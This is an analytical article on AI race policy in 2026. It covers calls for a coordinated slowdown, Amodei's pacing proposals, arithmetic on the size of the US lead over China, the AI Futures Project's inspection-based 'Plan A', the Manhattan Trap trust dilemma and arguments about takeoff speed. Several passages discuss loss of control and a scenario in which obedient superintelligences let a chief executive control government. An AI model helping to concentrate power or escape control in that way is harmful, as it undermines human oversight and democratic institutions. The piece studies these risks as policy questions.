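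Many AI company employees wanted a slowdown that didn't depend on anyone's lead. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that about 1,000 of them had signed a petition asking for the government to be able to slow AI development and to coordinate this with other countries. According to Fortune (2026), they reasoned that a company that slows down alone may lose ground to less cautious rivals, so they wanted neutral rules that apply to every company at once, with checks that the slowdown is really happening. Leo Gao of OpenAI, who signed the petition, compared the coming intelligence explosion to a runaway nuclear chain reaction, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). By September, executives were asking governments and rivals for restraint that they felt unable to show alone, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

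The most specific request came from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI capabilities should advance more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. He estimated that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used the time to advance alignment (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*). He proposed first placing permanent outside evaluators inside each company, then agreeing on limits to the rate of progress among companies in democratic countries, and then attempting a worldwide agreement. The chief executives of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported him, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

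### Can a six-month lead pay for two years?

Amodei's year or two is about two to four times the American lead over China. If China keeps its pace, the United States can't gain more time than its lead without falling behind, however it spreads out the slowdown. Suppose American companies halve the computing power they use for capability research. By Kokotajlo's rule, their progress slows by about 28%, so a six-month lead lasts about 21 months. Over those 21 months, they gain six months, the same as if they had stopped completely for half a year.

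To gain a year or two without falling behind, the United States would therefore need China to slow down as well. Kumari (2026) notes in *AI slow down* that Amodei himself accepts this limit. He wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips, protect American models from theft and stop Chinese companies from training on those models' answers.

ChinaTalk argues that an American slowdown would also slow China down, because Chinese companies would have less to copy. If American companies held each new model back for an extra six months, Chinese companies would lose roughly six months of new models to learn from, and the gap might stay the same or widen. Limits on computing power or on automated research would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it.

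The argument is more convincing for delayed releases than for slower research, but delayed releases improve safety less. A company that holds back a model for six months can still use it to build the next one. The public gets more time to prepare for each model, but the company's own researchers may get no extra time before they face a system they can't control. If the company does slow its research, a follower six months behind will eventually catch up. The follower would then probably progress more slowly, because it would have nothing left to copy and would have to make its own discoveries.

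By late 2026, the main disagreement was over how much time safety requires. In November, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and stressed that the size of the risk depends on how people build AI. Lifland (2026) replied for the AI Futures Project, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, that making the risk very small would take many years. The American lead is nowhere near that long, so he thought reducing the risk that far would probably also require a deal with China. He recommended pausing as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious. If China proved determined to race regardless, he would resume development and go as slowly as possible without losing. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could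 build AI safely.

If Lifland is right about the time required, neither a six-month lead nor a 14-month lead would be enough, but six months might be plenty if AI can do most of the alignment research.

### A plan that needs no lead

The AI Futures Project published its own answer, *AI 2040*, in July 2026. It recommends a "Plan A" in the form of a story. In the story, developers would have built superintelligence in 2030 if governments had not acted. Instead, the United States and China agree to slow down, and it arrives in 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan spreads about a year of development over about a decade.

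Kokotajlo told Lawfare how it compares with the alternatives. Under Plan D, the United States races as fast as it can. Plan C spends a few months of the American lead on safety. Plan B also tries to slow China against its will, which could mean anything from stricter chip controls to sabotage or missile strikes. Plan S stops development altogether.

Under Plan A, all new AI research and training happens in data centres where inspectors from several countries make sure that everything is recorded and published. Separate data centres serve customers, whose conversations stay private. The connections between chips in these centres are so slow that training a new model there would be very inefficient. Because everyone can see the research, other countries would notice at once if one started to race, and nobody would need a lead as protection against cheating. Publication is also meant to let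 developers in other countries catch up, so that no one gains a monopoly.

The plan is most dangerous if it fails halfway. After a few years of agreement, the world might have 100 times as much AI computing power, and by Kokotajlo's rule research would go about ten times as fast. A race to superintelligence that would have taken a year at the start might then take five weeks. The plan would therefore make the new data centres easy to destroy, so that a country that feared cheating could return the world's computing power to its starting level.

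The published methods would still be known after the computers were destroyed. The United States would keep its advantage in older chips, but it would have given up whatever lead it had in research, and a smaller lead leaves less room for caution. The safety research from the years of agreement would also survive. Whether the world would be better off than without the agreement depends on whether safety research or knowledge of how to build AI had advanced more. A small group outside the agreement might also find a way to build superintelligence with so little computing power that inspectors of large data centres would miss it.

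Even with the slowdown, only 8% of Americans in the story are in paid work by the mid-2030s, according to Rodriguez and Cox. Kokotajlo now thinks the story is wrong to have almost nothing important happen before the deal with China. He expects the United States would be more likely to get a deal if it had already imposed similar rules at home.

### Whether careful developers should stay in front

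Without such an agreement, a careful developer must decide whether to compete for the lead. Amodei describes Anthropic's choice as a middle way. If careful people don't build AI, the world loses its benefits or authoritarian governments get it first. If a careful company succeeds commercially, it may push others to compete on safety too. A leading company can also study the most capable systems before anyone else, and if it is ahead at the critical moment, it can decide to wait.

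But a careful company that competes for first place may bring takeoff closer. Suppose its presence makes the whole industry 10% faster during the four years before takeoff. Takeoff then begins about 4.4 months earlier, with the company three months ahead. If a month during takeoff is worth ten months before it, as the commenter guessed, competing is worthwhile as long as the chance that the company will really use its lead for safety is at least 15%. If a month during takeoff is worth only two months before it, the chance has to be at least 73%.

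There are good reasons to doubt that a leading project would use its lead for safety. The evidence of danger may be unclear, as in "AI 2027", while the disadvantages of waiting are obvious to investors and staff. A government may also want the lead for military deterrence, and a month of it used for safety is no longer available for that. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks what the United States is supposed to lead in, by how much and for how long. He also asks why anyone should assume that the United States will still control AI if it becomes powerful enough to outweigh industry, energy and alliances.

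The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 show that companies will give up some time when something has visibly gone wrong. But the pauses whose length is known were short compared with the leads, and nobody has yet seen a company give up most of its lead because of a danger that had not yet caused harm.

Even if the company uses its lead well, it may end up with too much power. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that a chief executive with an army of perfectly obedient superintelligences might be able to control the American government. Outsiders would therefore gain little from the lead of a project loyal only to its owners. A project aligned with humanity would have to convince everyone else of its alignment, and winning would not be enough to do that.

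### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, apply a similar objection to countries. Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, and others have argued that the US should race to build superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman accept the main assumptions of this argument, which are that the first country to build superintelligence gets a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and act to protect their own survival. But they argue that, under these assumptions, racing is extremely dangerous.

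A lead long enough to give the leader time for safety work could also be long enough to provoke an attack. Governments that feared domination might steal the American project's results, which would remove the lead, or attack its data centres, which could start a war. They would have less reason to attack if they expected to win the race themselves, but then the race would be close and the leader would have no time to spare for safety.

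Under the same assumptions, the winner is more likely to lose control of its AI. If superintelligence improved military power only gradually, other countries could keep up or step in, so a decisive advantage probably requires a very rapid leap in capability, which leaves little time to develop new methods of control. If people do keep control, the few who hold it would have a decisive advantage over their own country as well as others.

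Katzke and Futerman conclude that countries face a *trust dilemma*, in which each would rather hold back if it expected the other to do the same. In their example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a country does better on average by holding back if it thinks the chance that the other will too is greater than one in nine. Advocates of racing assume different payoffs. In the version Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum attribute to them, a country gets 4 for racing alone and 3 if both hold back, and it does better by racing whatever the other does.

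In another of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States expects a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. It considers these outcomes equally bad, so it goes ahead. Inspections that brought the chance of China building it below 10% would reverse the decision, as would a race so hasty that the chance of losing control rose above 20%.

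The best reply to the trap argument is that governments may understand the advantage without believing in the danger. A leader who is sure of keeping control and doesn't expect an attack sees the same payoffs as the advocates of racing. Kumari reports that when Amodei called for a slower pace, President Trump answered that "whoever wins AI wins". According to Alberto, the Chinese newspaper Global Times treated the proposal as an attempt to hold China back. Katzke and Futerman have shown that two governments that understand both the advantage and the danger could prefer to hold back, but not that the governments of 2026 understood both.

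Katzke and Futerman's confidence in inspections is also harder to share than it was in 2024. They expected a superintelligence project to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI and to have little connection with the rest of the economy. Instead, the companies closest to superintelligence sell their models to millions of customers and use them to write their own software. Plan A separates training models from serving customers in an attempt to recreate the distinction Katzke and Futerman assumed.

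### Starting early in order to go slowly

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, once gave a different reason to move quickly. He wrote that an early start followed by a slow takeoff was probably the safest combination. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* sets out the strongest form of this argument without fully accepting it.

Some who favor an early start and a slow takeoff grant that a late start and a slow takeoff would be safer still, but they argue that a late start makes a slow takeoff less likely. The longer developers wait, the more unused computing power builds up (an *overhang*), and capabilities may jump when somebody uses it. More developers may also have joined by then, including less cautious ones, which would make it harder to agree on a slower pace. If months during takeoff are more valuable than months before it, giving up some of the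 earlier months to gain more during takeoff makes sense.

A commenter objected that nobody can choose a slow takeoff, because takeoff speed depends mostly on the technology. Another replied with two possible worlds. In one, takeoff is fast and alignment is hard, so humanity has no chance if companies hurry and a 1% chance if they don't. In the other, unused computing power matters a lot and alignment is merely tricky, so hurrying raises the chance from 5% to 50%. If both worlds are equally likely, hurrying gives an average chance of 25% and not hurrying gives 3%. The two policies would be almost equal without the guess that hurrying raises the chance tenfold in the second world.

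The same kind of reasoning counts against an early pause. A third commenter estimated that pausing for six months now might shorten the later, more dangerous period by three, because chips keep improving while research stands still. If a late month is worth ten early ones, that pause does five times as much harm as good. This result depends on chips continuing to accumulate during the pause, so an agreement that also limited chip production would remove most of the harm. Another commenter thought chips would be easier to control than software, because they depend on a fragile chain of suppliers in several countries. The argument is also a problem for a company that hurries to use up the overhang while paying for more data centres, since each new one can add computing power that makes a later takeoff faster.

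A slow takeoff is safer for an aligned project if its precautions depend on people, institutions or long observation. The advantage is largest when discoveries spread and a fast takeoff would shrink the project's lead to days. A fast takeoff is at least as safe only if AI can do nearly all of the safety work and the project has good grounds to trust the results. Nobody has shown that either condition will hold, which favors a slow takeoff. But a slow takeoff also gives other countries more time to realize they are losing and attack, so the extra time is most useful if governments use it to reach an agreement.
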